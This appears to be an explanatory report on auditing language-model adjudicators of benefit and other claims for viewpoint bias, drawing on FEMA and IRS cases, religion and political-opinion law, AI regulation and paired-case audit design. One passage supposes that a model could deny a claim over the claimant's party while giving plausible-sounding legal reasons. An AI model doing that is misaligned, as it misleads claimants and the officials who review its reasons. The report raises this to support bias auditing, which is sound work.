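# Testing whether AI adjudicators give different outcomes depending on a claimant's viewpoint

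## What would it mean for an AI adjudicator to favour a viewpoint?

An AI adjudicator is a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that decides a person's claim or scores, sorts or summarises it for whoever decides. The claim may be for unemployment benefit, an insurance payment, a loan, asylum or free legal help. Claim files often reveal something about the claimant's viewpoint, meaning their political affiliation or opinions, religion or lack of one, or stated moral values. An adjudicator favours a viewpoint when that information changes what happens to the claim while the facts of the case stay the same. Human officials have done this, and two American episodes show how it happens and how hard it is to establish afterwards.

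### Two cases involving human officials

In October 2024, after Hurricane Milton hit Florida, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) sent crews door to door to reach survivors. One supervisor, Marn'i Washington, told her crew to "avoid homes advertising Trump". FEMA (2024) acknowledged the instruction in a letter to Senator Katie Britt that November. According to the U.S. Office of Special Counsel's *OSC Files Hatch Act Complaint Seeking Discipline Against FEMA Employee* (2025), Washington violated the Hatch Act, a law meant to keep federal programmes nonpartisan, by giving the instruction repeatedly.

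In August 2026 the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, FEMA's parent department, put the number of skipped homes at 11. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *FEMA crew broke law by skipping homes with Trump signs* (2026) reports that crews canvassed 744,288 homes and other sites after Milton and the hurricane before it, and made no contact at 555,374 of them, for reasons such as private-property signs or safety. Eleven homes were too few for a comparison of totals to expose the instruction, which surfaced because several FEMA workers complained. The crew had also recorded the signs in its survey notes as the reason for passing by, so a supervisor who read the notes could have caught the problem sooner, according to Government Executive's *DHS watchdog says Noem-era policy hampered probe into FEMA employees skipping homes* (2026).

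The extent of the practice is still disputed. Deanne Criswell, who ran FEMA at the time, calls it the isolated conduct of one crew. The DHS Privacy Office (2025) concluded that FEMA staff had recorded political beliefs and acted on them as far back as Hurricane Ida in 2021, though its published summary gives no count of homes. The inspector general could not settle the matter because FEMA delayed access to the records, and in September 2025 a contractor shut down the system that held them. Washington disputes the description of what she did. According to Government Executive, she told The Washington Post that her crew avoided only homes with both a Trump sign and some other indication of hostility, such as a warning that the owner would shoot trespassers.

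An older case, at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), affected groups on both sides of politics. Between May 2010 and May 2012, IRS staff selected applications for tax-exempt status for extra review because of the applicants' names ("Tea Party", "Patriots") or policy positions. They should have selected them based on signs of significant campaigning. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration reported this in 2013 and then examined 17 further criteria, including "Progressive", "Occupy" and "We the People". Its *Review of Selected Criteria Used to Identify Tax-Exempt Applications for Review* (2017) confirmed that staff had processed 83 political cases because of these criteria, but could not determine whether the same was true of another 63. "Progressive" accounted for 61 of the 146 cases, and the IRS closed 53 of those 61 within a year.

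The burden was still uneven. After investigating for more than two years, the Senate Finance Committee concluded in 2015 that most of the political applications set aside came from Tea Party and conservative groups. In the IRS's own count of 199 applications in one legal category, about three quarters had names that looked conservative and fewer than ten had names that looked liberal. The inspector general did not rule on whether each of the 17 later criteria was appropriate, but the auditors repeated that selecting applications by name or policy position is inappropriate.

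Much of the harm the IRS did to these groups came from delays, some lasting years, and unnecessary questions rather than from refusals. A useful definition of an outcome therefore has to include delay and extra scrutiny as well as the final decision.

The tax auditors also lacked records, because the IRS had kept no list of the cases selected for 16 of the 17 criteria. About a quarter of the 83 employees they wanted to interview had left the government, and only three of those former employees agreed to talk. An auditor can give a language model the same application again with a different name at the top, which nobody could do with the IRS officials.

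### How a language model handles a claim

Suppose a warehouse worker misses a shift, the state agency refuses her unemployment benefit, and she appeals. The notice she gave her employer was arguably adequate, so a careful official could rule either way. Her file also mentions that she volunteers for a political party, which has no bearing on whether her notice was adequate.

An AI adjudicator receives all of this as one long text. The text begins with the rules to apply and the form the answer should take, followed by her file, with its forms, letters and perhaps a transcript of the hearing. From this text the model computes a probability for every possible next word or word fragment, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats this until it has produced a full answer, typically a decision or a score with written reasons. The line about the party goes through the same calculation as the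 line about her notice. Whoever writes the instructions can tell the model to disregard politics, but no separate mechanism guarantees that it will.

A model usually chooses each word partly by chance, so the same file can produce a grant in one run and a refusal in the next. A setting called temperature controls how much chance is involved. At zero, the model always takes the most probable word, and Steenhuis and Westermann (2024), in *Getting in the Door*, chose that setting for a legal-aid tool in Missouri. Even at zero, small rounding differences in the computers that run a model can change which of two almost equally probable words it picks, and one different word early on can change the rest of the answer.

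A model's written reasons come from the same process as its decision, and they may not mention everything that influenced it. FEMA's crew recorded the Trump signs in its notes, but a model might refuse the warehouse worker's appeal because of her party and give only plausible-sounding reasons about the law of notice.

### Deciding, scoring, sorting and summarising

A model that *decides* produces the ruling itself, even if a person must sign it. Nevada has built such a tool for unemployment appeals like the warehouse worker's. According to Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025), software transcribes the Zoom hearing, and the AI compares the transcript with relevant cases and with state and federal law. It then recommends a decision, which an official called an appeals referee checks. According to Gizmodo's *Google's AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed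 Workers Get Benefits*, the state planned to use Google's Vertex AI service to connect an existing model to a database of Nevada unemployment law and earlier appeals.

The agency's account of its own progress should be discounted somewhat. *Transforming Public Service* (2025), an award entry by the Nevada Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation, presented a cut of up to 75 per cent in turnaround time as already achieved. But in March 2026 the department was still testing the tool on old appeals and expected to start using it within weeks, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*. During testing, the tool had at times cited the wrong Nevada law and missed documents in the file. The department's director, Christopher Sewell, said his staff had fixed these faults.

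Nevada's contract with Google requires the tool to make decisions that state workers judge correct nine times out of ten. That standard does not measure whether the tool favours a viewpoint. If volunteers for one party filed 100 of every 1,000 appeals, the tool could decide all 100 wrongly and the other 900 correctly, and still meet the standard.

Sewell stresses that a human reviews everything. State senator Skip Daly expects referees to grow comfortable and rely on the drafts. Junggab Son, a computer scientist who looked over the contract and security documents for The Nevada Independent, also thinks reviewers could trust the tool too much. Review is probably weakest in a case like the warehouse worker's, where either ruling is defensible, because a competent draft would contain no error for the referee to find.

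*Scoring* means attaching a number or grade to a claim, such as a risk of fraud. The best-studied scoring tools come from criminal justice, where they estimate the chance that a defendant will reoffend or fail to appear in court. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) found that most of the tools in service are older statistical formulas, not AI adjudicators. These formulas use a few recorded fields, such as age and criminal history. A judge also picks up salient but irrelevant cues, such as a defendant's demeanour, which the paper treats as noise. A language model that scores a whole file is closer to the judge here, because it takes in whatever the file contains.

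The effect of a skewed score on the final outcome depends on the person who receives it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that judges often override risk scores and that the scores have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. In *Bias in the Loop*, Ugale (2026) warns that government fraud examiners, by contrast, may rely too heavily on an AI's risk score.

A model that *sorts* sends claims down different paths. The Missouri tool sorts tenants seeking free legal help before they join a telephone queue that can last hours. Ordinary code first checks location and the statutory requirements. The language model then receives a legal-aid programme's intake rules and the problem as the tenant described it, and returns one of three answers: qualifies, does not qualify, or a follow-up question. It can ask up to ten follow-up questions. The tenant sees a hedged result ("you probably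 qualify") and, whatever the result, a link to the full application. A tenant discouraged by the result may not apply, in which case no lawyer sees the case.

Steenhuis and Westermann tested eight models from 2023 and 2024 on 48 combinations of a scenario and a set of rules. They measured accuracy and did not vary any trait of the applicant. Across the 384 answers, they counted 3 wrongful denials, 49 wrongful acceptances and 83 needless follow-up questions. The low number of wrongful denials is somewhat reassuring. But the IRS also burdened the groups it singled out with needless questions, and an audit of denials alone would miss a model that asked one party's supporters more of these questions.

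The last role is *summarising*, where the model condenses a file for someone else who makes the decision. Nevada's tool does this too, summarising appeal documents and hearing transcripts as well as making recommendations. A summary can influence the decision even though it contains no verdict. In the warehouse worker's case, the model might write that she "gave notice" or that she "claims to have given notice". It might mention her party work to a referee who would never have reached page 40 of the file, or it might leave it out.

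### A counterfactual definition

In all four roles the test is the same. An AI adjudicator treats people unequally by viewpoint if the outcome changes when only the viewpoint changes. Because the output involves chance, the exact version compares probabilities. Let F stand for everything in the file apart from the claimant's viewpoint, and let A and B be two viewpoints. Treatment is unequal when

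P(favourable outcome | F, A) ≠ P(favourable outcome | F, B).

If the adjudicator gives a score, the average score replaces the probability. If it writes a summary, the outcome might be whether the summary includes the fact that helps the claimant most.

The definition does not depend on motive, which helps in assessing Washington's defence. Suppose her crew skipped only homes that had both a Trump sign and a threatening one. The question is whether the crew would have knocked at a house with only the threatening sign. If so, the Trump sign determined the choice, however sincere the fear. If the crew would have skipped that house too, safety explains the choice and the Trump sign made no difference.

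Changing only the viewpoint is difficult. Deleting the warehouse worker's volunteering also removes evidence about how she spends her time, which might bear on whether she is available for work. Replacing the party she volunteers for with another party, or with a chess club, isolates the politics better. A difference that meets the definition is not always wrong, since some claims, such as asylum from religious persecution, lawfully depend on belief.

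A model's political leaning is the tendency of its own answers on topics such as taxation or abortion to fall to the left or right of some reference group's. This is distinct from favouring a viewpoint in rulings, since a leaning might or might not carry over into them. A referee, for example, can vote loyally for one party and still decide appeals evenly.

Unequal averages between groups don't establish unequal treatment either. Three quarters of the applications the IRS flagged looked conservative, but this would be weak evidence of bias if conservative groups had sent in three quarters of the applications that showed signs of campaigning. The list of names that IRS staff searched for was stronger evidence. Averages can also differ by race when race is not an input. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that risk tools in American courts leave out race but usually include age, and that Black defendants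 tend to be younger than white ones. Equal averages can also hide unequal treatment, because a model could approve both parties' volunteers at the same rate while marking down the party whose members had brought the stronger cases.

Plain inconsistency is the easiest of these to mistake for bias. A model might grant the warehouse worker's appeal in 60 per cent of runs, whichever party she volunteers for. That model is erratic but treats the parties equally. If her file were run once with each party, the two rulings would still differ 48 per cent of the time. If a second model granted the appeal in 60 per cent of runs for one party and 45 per cent for the other, the two rulings would differ 51 per cent of the time. A single pair of rulings is therefore little help in telling the biased model from the fair one.

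## When may a claimant's beliefs affect the outcome?

An insurer deciding a flood claim has no reason to ask how the homeowner votes. An official deciding an asylum claim may have to ask about politics, because the law protects people whose governments persecute them for their opinions or religion. An auditor who expected both to ignore belief would penalize the asylum official for applying the law correctly. Auditors therefore have to establish how belief may lawfully affect a claim before testing how an AI adjudicator handles it.

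### Irrelevant, essential, or evidence of something else

A claimant's beliefs are irrelevant to most claims. A flood claim depends on the policy, the damage and the cost of repairs. Adding a party membership to the file, or switching it to a rival party, should not change the chance of payment. The warehouse worker's beliefs are also irrelevant to her appeal if the only dispute is whether she gave adequate notice.

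In some claims, the claimant must prove a belief to win. Under the 1951 Refugee Convention, a refugee must have a well-founded fear of persecution for one of five reasons, two of which are religion and political opinion. If an auditor deletes the applicant's church from the file, there may be no claim left, so a lower grant rate after the deletion isn't evidence of bias. The auditor can test for bias only by swapping comparable beliefs. The auditor might compare an applicant from a left-wing party whose members are jailed in one country with an applicant from a right-wing party whose members are jailed in another, keeping the evidence of danger equally strong.

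"Comparable" here means having the same legal position, even if the beliefs differ. Under American law, exemption from military service for conscientious objectors can depend on fine distinctions between beliefs. In *Welsh v. United States* (1970), the Supreme Court ruled for a man whose objection to war was moral and not conventionally religious. A year later, in *Gillette v. United States*, it refused to exempt people who objected only to a particular war. Replacing a Quaker claimant with a secular pacifist should therefore not change the outcome, but replacing a pacifist with someone who opposes only one war may properly change it.

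Belief can also be evidence about a disputed fact. Suppose the warehouse worker's employer says she skipped her shift to attend a party rally, and she says she was ill. Her volunteering then has some bearing on where she was. American courts allow such inferences but limit them. Rule 610 of the Federal Rules of Evidence bars lawyers from using a witness's religious beliefs to attack or support the witness's credibility. Evidence of membership in a group can still be admitted if the membership gives the witness a reason to lie. In *United States v. Abel* (1984), the Supreme Court let prosecutors show that a defence witness and the defendant belonged to a prison gang whose members had sworn to lie for one another. In *Dawson v. Delaware* (1992), it threw out a death sentence because prosecutors had told the jury that the defendant belonged to a racist prison gang without connecting his membership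 to any issue in the case.

An auditor can test in two ways whether a model uses a worker's party membership only to infer where she was. The first is to swap in a belief that supports the same inference equally well, such as membership of a rival party that held a rally on the same day. The second is to settle the disputed fact by adding, for example, a clinic record showing that she was in a waiting room throughout her shift. Her party should then no longer affect the outcome. If it still lowers her chances, the model is using it for something other than working out where she was.

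### The Saturday shift

Now suppose the warehouse worker was fired for refusing a Saturday shift because she is a Seventh-day Adventist and Saturday is her Sabbath. The state denies her unemployment benefits because she was not "available for work". The facts of the U.S. Supreme Court case *Sherbert v. Verner* (1963) are nearly the same. Adell Sherbert, a textile worker in South Carolina, lost her job because she would not work on Saturdays, and she could not find another job that let her take them off. The state found that she had turned down suitable work without good cause.

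The Court ruled for her seven to two. Justice William Brennan wrote that the state had made her choose between her religion and her benefit, which burdened her faith as much as a fine for Saturday worship would. Only a compelling state interest could justify that burden. South Carolina suggested that dishonest claimants might fake religious objections, but it offered no proof that any had.

Brennan also compared Sherbert with a Sunday worshipper, which resembles a swap. When South Carolina let textile mills open on Sundays in an emergency, its law protected employees who conscientiously refused to work that day, so a Sunday worshipper was unlikely to face Sherbert's choice. Brennan thought this religious discrimination made the denial of her benefits worse.

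In the warehouse worker's new case, an auditor learns more by changing her religion than by deleting it. If her religion is deleted, she has turned down Saturday work for no stated reason, and the agency may be entitled to deny her claim, so a drop in her chances would not be a sign of bias. If the auditor changes her religion, the shift should change to match, so that an Adventist or a Jew refuses a Saturday and a Baptist refuses a Sunday. The approval rate should be the same for all of them.

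*Thomas v. Review Board* (1981) concerns how closely an adjudicator may examine a belief. Thomas, a Jehovah's Witness, worked in an Indiana foundry that made sheet steel. When it closed, his employer moved him to a department that made tank turrets. Every other department also made weapons, so he asked to be laid off, and when the company refused he quit. The state's hearing referee accepted that he had left because of his religion but denied him unemployment benefits anyway. Indiana's highest court then called his objection more a "personal philosophical choice" than a religious one. It noted that he was "struggling" with his beliefs and could not explain them precisely, and that another Witness at the plant saw nothing wrong with the work.

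The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the decision. It held that an adjudicator should ask only whether the claimant acted from an honest conviction that his religion forbade the work. The belief need not be logical or consistent, and other members of the faith need not share it. The Court still allowed for rejecting a claim that was bizarre and clearly not religious.

A language model could easily repeat the Indiana court's mistake. It was trained on a lot of writing about what each religion teaches, so it might treat a claimant who departs from the standard account as insincere. Swapping one religion for another might not reveal this, so the auditor also needs pairs of cases within one religion. In each pair, one claimant states an orthodox belief fluently and the other states an unusual one haltingly, with equal evidence that both are sincere.

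The Court also wrote that the First Amendment's guarantee of free exercise protects only beliefs rooted in religion. A secular pacifist who quit the turret line would not have had Thomas's constitutional claim, although he could have qualified as a conscientious objector under *Welsh*. So whether two beliefs are comparable can depend on which law governs the claim.

### Should a neutral adjudicator ignore belief or accommodate it?

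Justice John Marshall Harlan dissented in *Sherbert*, denying that South Carolina had discriminated at all. Its courts had consistently refused benefits to anyone unavailable for work for personal reasons, however compelling, and had treated Sherbert the same way. He thought the majority was forcing the state to single out religious claimants for financial help while it refused others who behaved identically. In his view, the Constitution allowed the state to make an exception for Sabbath observers but did not require one. Brennan answered that paying Sherbert reflected "the governmental obligation of neutrality in the face of religious differences".

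Justice Harlan compared claimants by their conduct, so he treated a Sabbath observer and a parent without childcare on Saturdays as being in the same position. Justice Brennan asked whether the rule pressured someone to abandon a religious practice, and the parent faced no such pressure. An AI adjudicator that followed Harlan would refuse both claimants, while one that followed Brennan would pay the Sabbath observer and might refuse the parent.

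A test that removed religion from the file would clear the first adjudicator and flag the second, which is the reverse of the correct result if *Sherbert* is the governing law. Swapping one faith for another avoids this problem. Harlan and Brennan would both have objected to an agency that paid Sunday worshippers but not Saturday worshippers, so the auditor can run this test without deciding which of them was right.

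Harlan's position later gained support. In *Employment Division v. Smith* (1990), the U.S. Supreme Court held that neutral, generally applicable laws survive free-exercise challenges. Oregon had refused unemployment benefit to two men fired for taking peyote, an illegal drug, at a Native American Church ceremony. But the Court preserved *Sherbert* for programmes in which officials weigh each person's reasons individually. The National Constitution Center, a museum and educational body, also reads *Sherbert* narrowly, to mean that a state that permits absences for other reasons cannot refuse religious ones. Unemployment agencies routinely judge whether a claimant had good cause, so the warehouse worker still has a strong case.

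European human rights law can also require accommodation. In *Thlimmenos v. Greece* (2000), the authorities had refused to appoint a Jehovah's Witness as a chartered accountant because of his criminal conviction for refusing to wear a military uniform. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in his favour. It reasoned that a state discriminates if it has no good reason for treating people alike when their situations differ significantly.

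For benefit claims, accommodation seems the better reading of neutrality, since the agency already considers individual excuses. But it requires the adjudicator to judge whether a claimant's beliefs are sincere, which can introduce bias.

### When the reasons are hostile

An adjudicator can also break the law by how it reasons. In 2012 Jack Phillips, a Colorado baker, told a same-sex couple that his religion prevented him from making their wedding cake, though he would sell them other baked goods. The state's civil rights commission ruled against him. The U.S. Supreme Court overturned that ruling in *Masterpiece Cakeshop, Ltd. v. Colorado Civil Rights Commission* (2018) because the commission had been hostile to his religion. The Court did not decide how to resolve the wider conflict between First Amendment rights and civil rights law, as the National Constitution Center notes.

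The Court relied on two sorts of evidence. First, commissioners had made disparaging remarks at public hearings, including one that compared Phillips's appeal to his faith with defences of slavery and the Holocaust, and no colleague had objected. Second, the state had treated his arguments differently from those of other bakers. In at least three cases, state officials had found that bakers could lawfully refuse to make cakes with messages demeaning gay people. The officials counted it in those bakers' favour that they were willing to sell the customer other products, but the commission dismissed the same point as irrelevant when Phillips made it.

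Someone auditing an AI adjudicator has to read its written reasons, because they may disparage a claimant's faith even when the decision is defensible. The auditor can also check whether the model accepts an argument from one side and rejects the same argument from the other.

The justices disagreed about whether the bakers' cases were comparable. Justice Elena Kagan, who voted with the majority, thought Colorado could lawfully have treated them differently, because the other bakers would have refused those messages to any customer, whereas Phillips refused a same-sex couple a wedding cake that he would have sold to an opposite-sex couple. Justice Neil Gorsuch, also in the majority, rejected the distinction. Auditors can expect the same argument over any politically charged swap, and they are more likely to be believed if they get agreement that the pairs are comparable before anyone sees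 the results.

### Who has protection, and against whom

A private company can sometimes lawfully refuse a claim because of the claimant's beliefs when a public agency could not. The United States and the United Kingdom protect religion broadly, but protection for political opinion varies much more.

| Law | Whom it binds | Religion | Political opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| US First Amendment | Federal, state and local government | Yes | Yes |
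| US federal employment and credit discrimination laws | Employers above a minimum size; lenders | Yes | No |
| Equality Act 2010 (Great Britain) | Employers, service providers, public bodies | Yes, including lack of religion | Only if it amounts to a philosophical belief |
| Fair Employment and Treatment Order 1998 (Northern Ireland) | Employers, service providers | Yes | Yes |
| Article 14, European Convention on Human Rights | States | Yes | Yes, where another Convention right is at stake |

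The First Amendment applies to Nevada's unemployment appeals, whichever company built the model, because the state makes the decision. It does not apply to a private insurer. Statutes prohibit only some kinds of viewpoint discrimination. The federal law on disaster aid, for example, forbids discrimination by religion but does not list politics, so the Florida residents whose homes FEMA skipped had to rely on the Constitution and general rules on official conduct.

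A few American jurisdictions go further. The District of Columbia forbids discrimination by political affiliation in employment, housing and services open to the public. Florida bars banks from refusing customers because of their political opinions. In most of the country, though, someone whose private insurer reduced a claim because of their party membership could not rely on federal discrimination law.

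The Equality Act protects "philosophical belief", and British tribunals decide what qualifies by a test from *Grainger v. Nicholson* (2009), which concerned an employee's belief in man-made climate change. The person must genuinely hold the belief, and it must be more than an opinion based on the information currently available. It must concern a weighty and substantial aspect of human life, and be cogent, serious, important and worthy of respect in a democratic society. The judge suggested that a political doctrine such as socialism or free-market capitalism might pass, but that support for a party might not. An audit in Great Britain that varies only the claimant's party membership would therefore test a trait that the Act may not cover. Varying the description of the claimant's underlying convictions would be a better test.

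Northern Ireland directly protects political opinion because of its history of sectarian discrimination. Its 1998 order does not protect opinions that approve of violence for political ends connected with Northern Ireland.

Article 14 of the European Convention on Human Rights prohibits discrimination based on religion and "political or other opinion", but it applies only alongside another Convention right. The European Court of Human Rights treats entitlement to welfare benefits as property protected by the Convention, so a state that paid benefits unequally based on claimants' viewpoints would have to justify the difference.

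### Duties that apply specifically to AI

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" uses. These include assessing creditworthiness, asylum applications or eligibility for public benefits, and pricing life and health insurance. Deciding flood insurance claims is not on the list. A model that only summarises files may also fall outside the high-risk category, because the Act exempts some preparatory tasks unless the system profiles people.

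These duties do not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the start date for the listed uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Systems already in service by then are covered only if their design changes significantly, except that providers and public authorities must ensure that systems intended for public authorities comply by 2 August 2030. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

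Once the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems apply, providers will have to check their data for biases that could lead to discrimination prohibited under EU law. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits discrimination by religion, belief and political opinion, so providers would be unwise to leave viewpoint out of that check. But the Act does not name viewpoint as a trait to test or prescribe testing with paired cases that differ only in the claimant's viewpoint.

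The amendment also lets more organisations use sensitive personal data, including political opinions and religious beliefs, to detect bias, but only if other data, including synthetic data, would not work. The European Union states that this permission does not require organisations that only use a high-risk system, or providers of other AI systems, to look for bias. A paired-case audit with invented claimants does not need the permission, which matters more to an agency that wants to compare outcomes among real claimants.

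The American federal rules seem closer to the subject. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which requires the language models that federal agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. The White House's Office of Management and Budget told agencies how to apply the order in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). Agencies must write both principles into new contracts and ask each vendor for its acceptable-use policy, summary documents about the model, guidance for users and a channel for complaints.

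That compulsory list does not include the results of bias tests, but an agency may request them if it decides it needs more information. OMB gives "testing prompt pairs for politically-oriented topics" as an example of such a test. A vendor might ask a model to argue for a tax cut and then against it, and compare the answers. This would measure the model's political leaning but not how it treats claimants.

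The neutrality principle is also poorly suited to claims. It forbids developers to encode partisan judgements *intentionally*, but a model could treat a claimant worse because of their party without anyone intending it. The guidance covers only federal purchases, so it does not apply to Nevada's system. It will lapse in December 2027 unless OMB's director extends it.

Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, objects that the guidance lets vendors evaluate themselves and requires no independent testing. Agencies need to amend existing contracts only "to the extent practicable", although most of the leading developers already had contracts. She also notes that complaints about biased outputs usually go to the vendor. Complaints are an even weaker check on claims decisions, because a refused claimant sees only one decision and cannot know what someone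 with different politics would have received.

The General Services Administration, which handles much federal purchasing, has written its own AI contract terms. Will (2026) reported in August that technology companies still objected to parts of the draft, including its "unbiased AI principles" (*Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The agency made some of the changes industry groups had asked for and set the terms to take effect on 19 October (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*).

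Banyas, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *ConsistencyAI*, read the executive order more broadly, taking its demand for truthfulness to mean that a model should give every user the same facts. In November 2025 they asked 25 models for five facts on each of 15 topics, repeating each request 100 times, each time with a different invented American persona. The models' consistency scores ranged from 0.67 to 0.91, where 1 means identical answers. The personas differed in traits such as age, sex, education and occupation, but not in party or religion, and the models answered questions instead of deciding claims. A viewpoint audit of an adjudicator would fit this reading of the order, but OMB has not asked for one.

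OMB's April 2025 memorandum on agencies' own use of AI is a better basis for requiring viewpoint audits, because it covers particular uses as well as the model. OMB tells agencies to identify and track their high-impact uses and to arrange an independent review before accepting the risk. The reviewer of a benefits system could insist on a viewpoint audit at that stage, though the memorandum does not specifically require one.

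State and local laws mostly concern traits other than belief. Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, required companies to guard against discrimination in important decisions and listed religion but not political opinion. Legislators postponed it before it took effect and have argued over its terms ever since. Colorado's 2021 law on insurers' algorithms also lists religion, but the test the state's insurance regulator drafted for life insurers in 2023 covered only race and ethnicity. Texas forbids using AI with intent to discriminate unlawfully, including by religion, but does not require a test.

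The AI Downside's *AI Is Screening Your CV — and It Has a Bias Problem* (2026) notes that New York City requires employers to obtain an independent bias audit of their hiring tools every year. The city's rules call for comparisons by sex, race and ethnicity only.

Older British equality law may require more than any of these. In *Bridges v. South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal ruled that a police force had breached its general equality duty because it never checked whether its facial-recognition software was biased by race or sex. That duty also covers religion and belief, so the same reasoning could apply to a benefits agency that never checked its AI adjudicator for religious bias. In Northern Ireland, the equivalent duty also covers political opinion, and public authorities must have arrangements to assess how their policies affect people of different political opinions and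 to monitor any harm.

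## How is a paired-case audit built?

None of these laws sets out how to test an adjudicator for viewpoint bias. The standard method is the paired-case audit, which compares the outcomes of cases that differ only in the claimant's viewpoint. Social scientists developed it by testing employers, long before anyone used it on a language model.

### Experiments on people

In 2004 the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan published the best-known experiment of this kind. They sent employers résumés with randomly assigned Black-sounding or white-sounding names. The résumés with white-sounding names drew 50 per cent more callbacks, as Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues recount in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025). Because the names were assigned at random, the quality of the résumés could not explain the difference.

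In *Does Politics Influence Hiring?*, Gift and Gift (2014) used the method to look for partisan bias. They chose heavily Republican Collin County in Texas and heavily Democratic Alameda County in California, wrote résumés for recent graduates, and used a focus group to check that skills and experience matched. Around the time of the 2012 election, they sent three résumés in response to each of 400 job advertisements. One applicant had worked on John McCain's presidential campaign, one on Barack Obama's, and one for a trade organisation.

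| Callback rate | Republican résumé | Trade-organisation résumé | Democratic résumé |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collin County (Republican) | 19.7% | 17.1% | 14.1% |
| Alameda County (Democratic) | 7.7% | 9.6% | 10.1% |

Without the trade-organisation résumé, the 5.6-point gap in Collin County could mean that employers rewarded Republicans, penalized Democrats or did both. Taking the counties together, Gift and Gift found a statistically reliable penalty for belonging to the local minority party and no reliable reward for belonging to the majority. The evidence for the penalty is only moderately strong, because they used one-tailed tests, which make significance easier to reach, and did not register their analysis beforehand. *Partisan Discrimination in Hiring* (Abel, Robbett and Stone, 2025) reports a later experiment with consistent results. Participants acting as employers offered candidates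 from the other party 7.5 per cent less, and both Democrats and Republicans did this.

*They Saw a Protest* (Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2012) tested whether politics also changes what people think happened. Participants acted as jurors in a lawsuit by protesters against police who had broken up their demonstration. Everyone watched the same video, but half believed it showed a protest against abortion outside a clinic, and half believed it showed a protest outside a military recruitment centre against the policy that kept openly gay people out of the armed forces.

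The participants then reported whether the protesters had blocked pedestrians. Among "hierarchical communitarians", roughly people who value traditional authority and group loyalty, 39 per cent reported blocking at the supposed clinic and 74 per cent at the supposed recruitment centre. Among "egalitarian individualists", the figures were 76 and 45 per cent.

In a jury pool split equally between these two groups, the biases would nearly cancel out, with 57.5 per cent seeing blocking at the clinic and 59.5 per cent at the recruitment centre. Biases may partly cancel in this way at an agency with many human referees, but not at one that puts every appeal through a single model. Even when biases cancel overall, a claimant can still be assigned a referee who is biased against them.

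In an account for the Cultural Cognition Project, Kahan writes that his team could find no stock footage that would pass for both protests, because the two kinds of protest tend to attract very different-looking people. The team instead cut scenes from 90 minutes of film of an anti-gay church's visit to Cambridge, Massachusetts, and the counterdemonstrators it attracted. A test run with judges and lawyers confirmed that viewers would believe either story. Someone auditing an AI adjudicator has the same problem with the written claim file, which has to be believable whichever viewpoint it contains.

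### Choosing the base cases

The best files for an audit are close cases that could be either approved or refused. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (2023), Tamkin, Askell and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude 2.0 on hypothetical decisions about people of different ages, races and genders. They measured bias in log odds, a scale on which a shift of +1 raises a 50 per cent chance of approval to 73 per cent. The same shift raises a 95 per cent chance only to about 98 per cent, so a large bias can be hard to see in a file with strong evidence.

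An audit cannot reveal a difference between groups if everyone passes. Chen and Xiao (2026) ran into this problem in *Beyond the Name*, which varied applicants' ethnic background and tested nine open-weight models (ones that anyone can download). They made each résumé miss some desirable criteria so that candidates would not all score at the top, but most of the models shortlisted everyone anyway.

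An auditor can avoid this by first running each file several times with no viewpoint in it and keeping the files that the model approves in, say, 30 to 70 per cent of runs. But a gap among borderline files overstates the gap across an agency's whole caseload, where most claims may be clear. The auditor should also run a random sample of ordinary files and report the two results separately.

The case files may be real or invented. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues started with 801 real applications for teaching jobs in Texas. They made eight versions of each, covering four races and two genders, by replacing names, pronouns and other signs of identity. Tamkin and colleagues instead used a language model to write decision questions with blanks for age, race and gender. They discarded 26 of the 96 questions, including any in which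 "yes" was not clearly good for the person. Human raters gave the remaining questions an average of 4.76 out of 5 for quality.

Real files are more convincing than invented ones, but they are harder to alter for a viewpoint audit. A claimant's religion may appear in her employer's name, her reason for taking a day off and a reference from her pastor. If an auditor changes the claimant from a Baptist to an atheist but leaves the pastor's reference in place, the file becomes inconsistent. Invented files avoid this problem, but they are tidier than the files agencies receive.

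### The warehouse worker in five versions

Suppose the warehouse worker missed a Thursday morning shift, and the agency's form asks every claimant about regular commitments outside work. The auditor writes five answers to that question and leaves the rest of the file unchanged.

| Version | Her answer on the form |
|---|---|
| Republican volunteer | On Tuesday evenings I volunteer for the county Republican Party, phoning members about meetings. |
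| Democratic volunteer | On Tuesday evenings I volunteer for the county Democratic Party, phoning members about meetings. |
| Church volunteer | On Tuesday evenings I volunteer for a local church, phoning members about meetings. |
| Secular-humanist volunteer | On Tuesday evenings I volunteer for a local secular humanist group, phoning members about meetings. |
| Chess-club volunteer | On Tuesday evenings I volunteer for a local chess club, phoning members about meetings. |

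The organisation's name is the cue, the words that reveal her viewpoint. The hours and duties stay the same so that no version makes her look busier or more responsible than another. The shift falls on a Thursday because volunteering on a Tuesday evening would be evidence about why she missed it.

The chess club is a placebo cue, a detail of similar length and prominence that reveals no viewpoint. A sixth, blank version leaves out both the question and the answer. Suppose the model approves 50 per cent of Republican versions, 57 per cent of Democratic ones, 58 per cent of chess club ones and 52 per cent of blank ones. The signed gap between the parties, the Republican approval rate minus the Democratic one, is −7 points. Judged against the chess club versions, the model seems to penalize Republicans and treat Democrats about normally. An auditor who compared the Republican version only with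 the blank one would find a gap of 2 points and might dismiss it.

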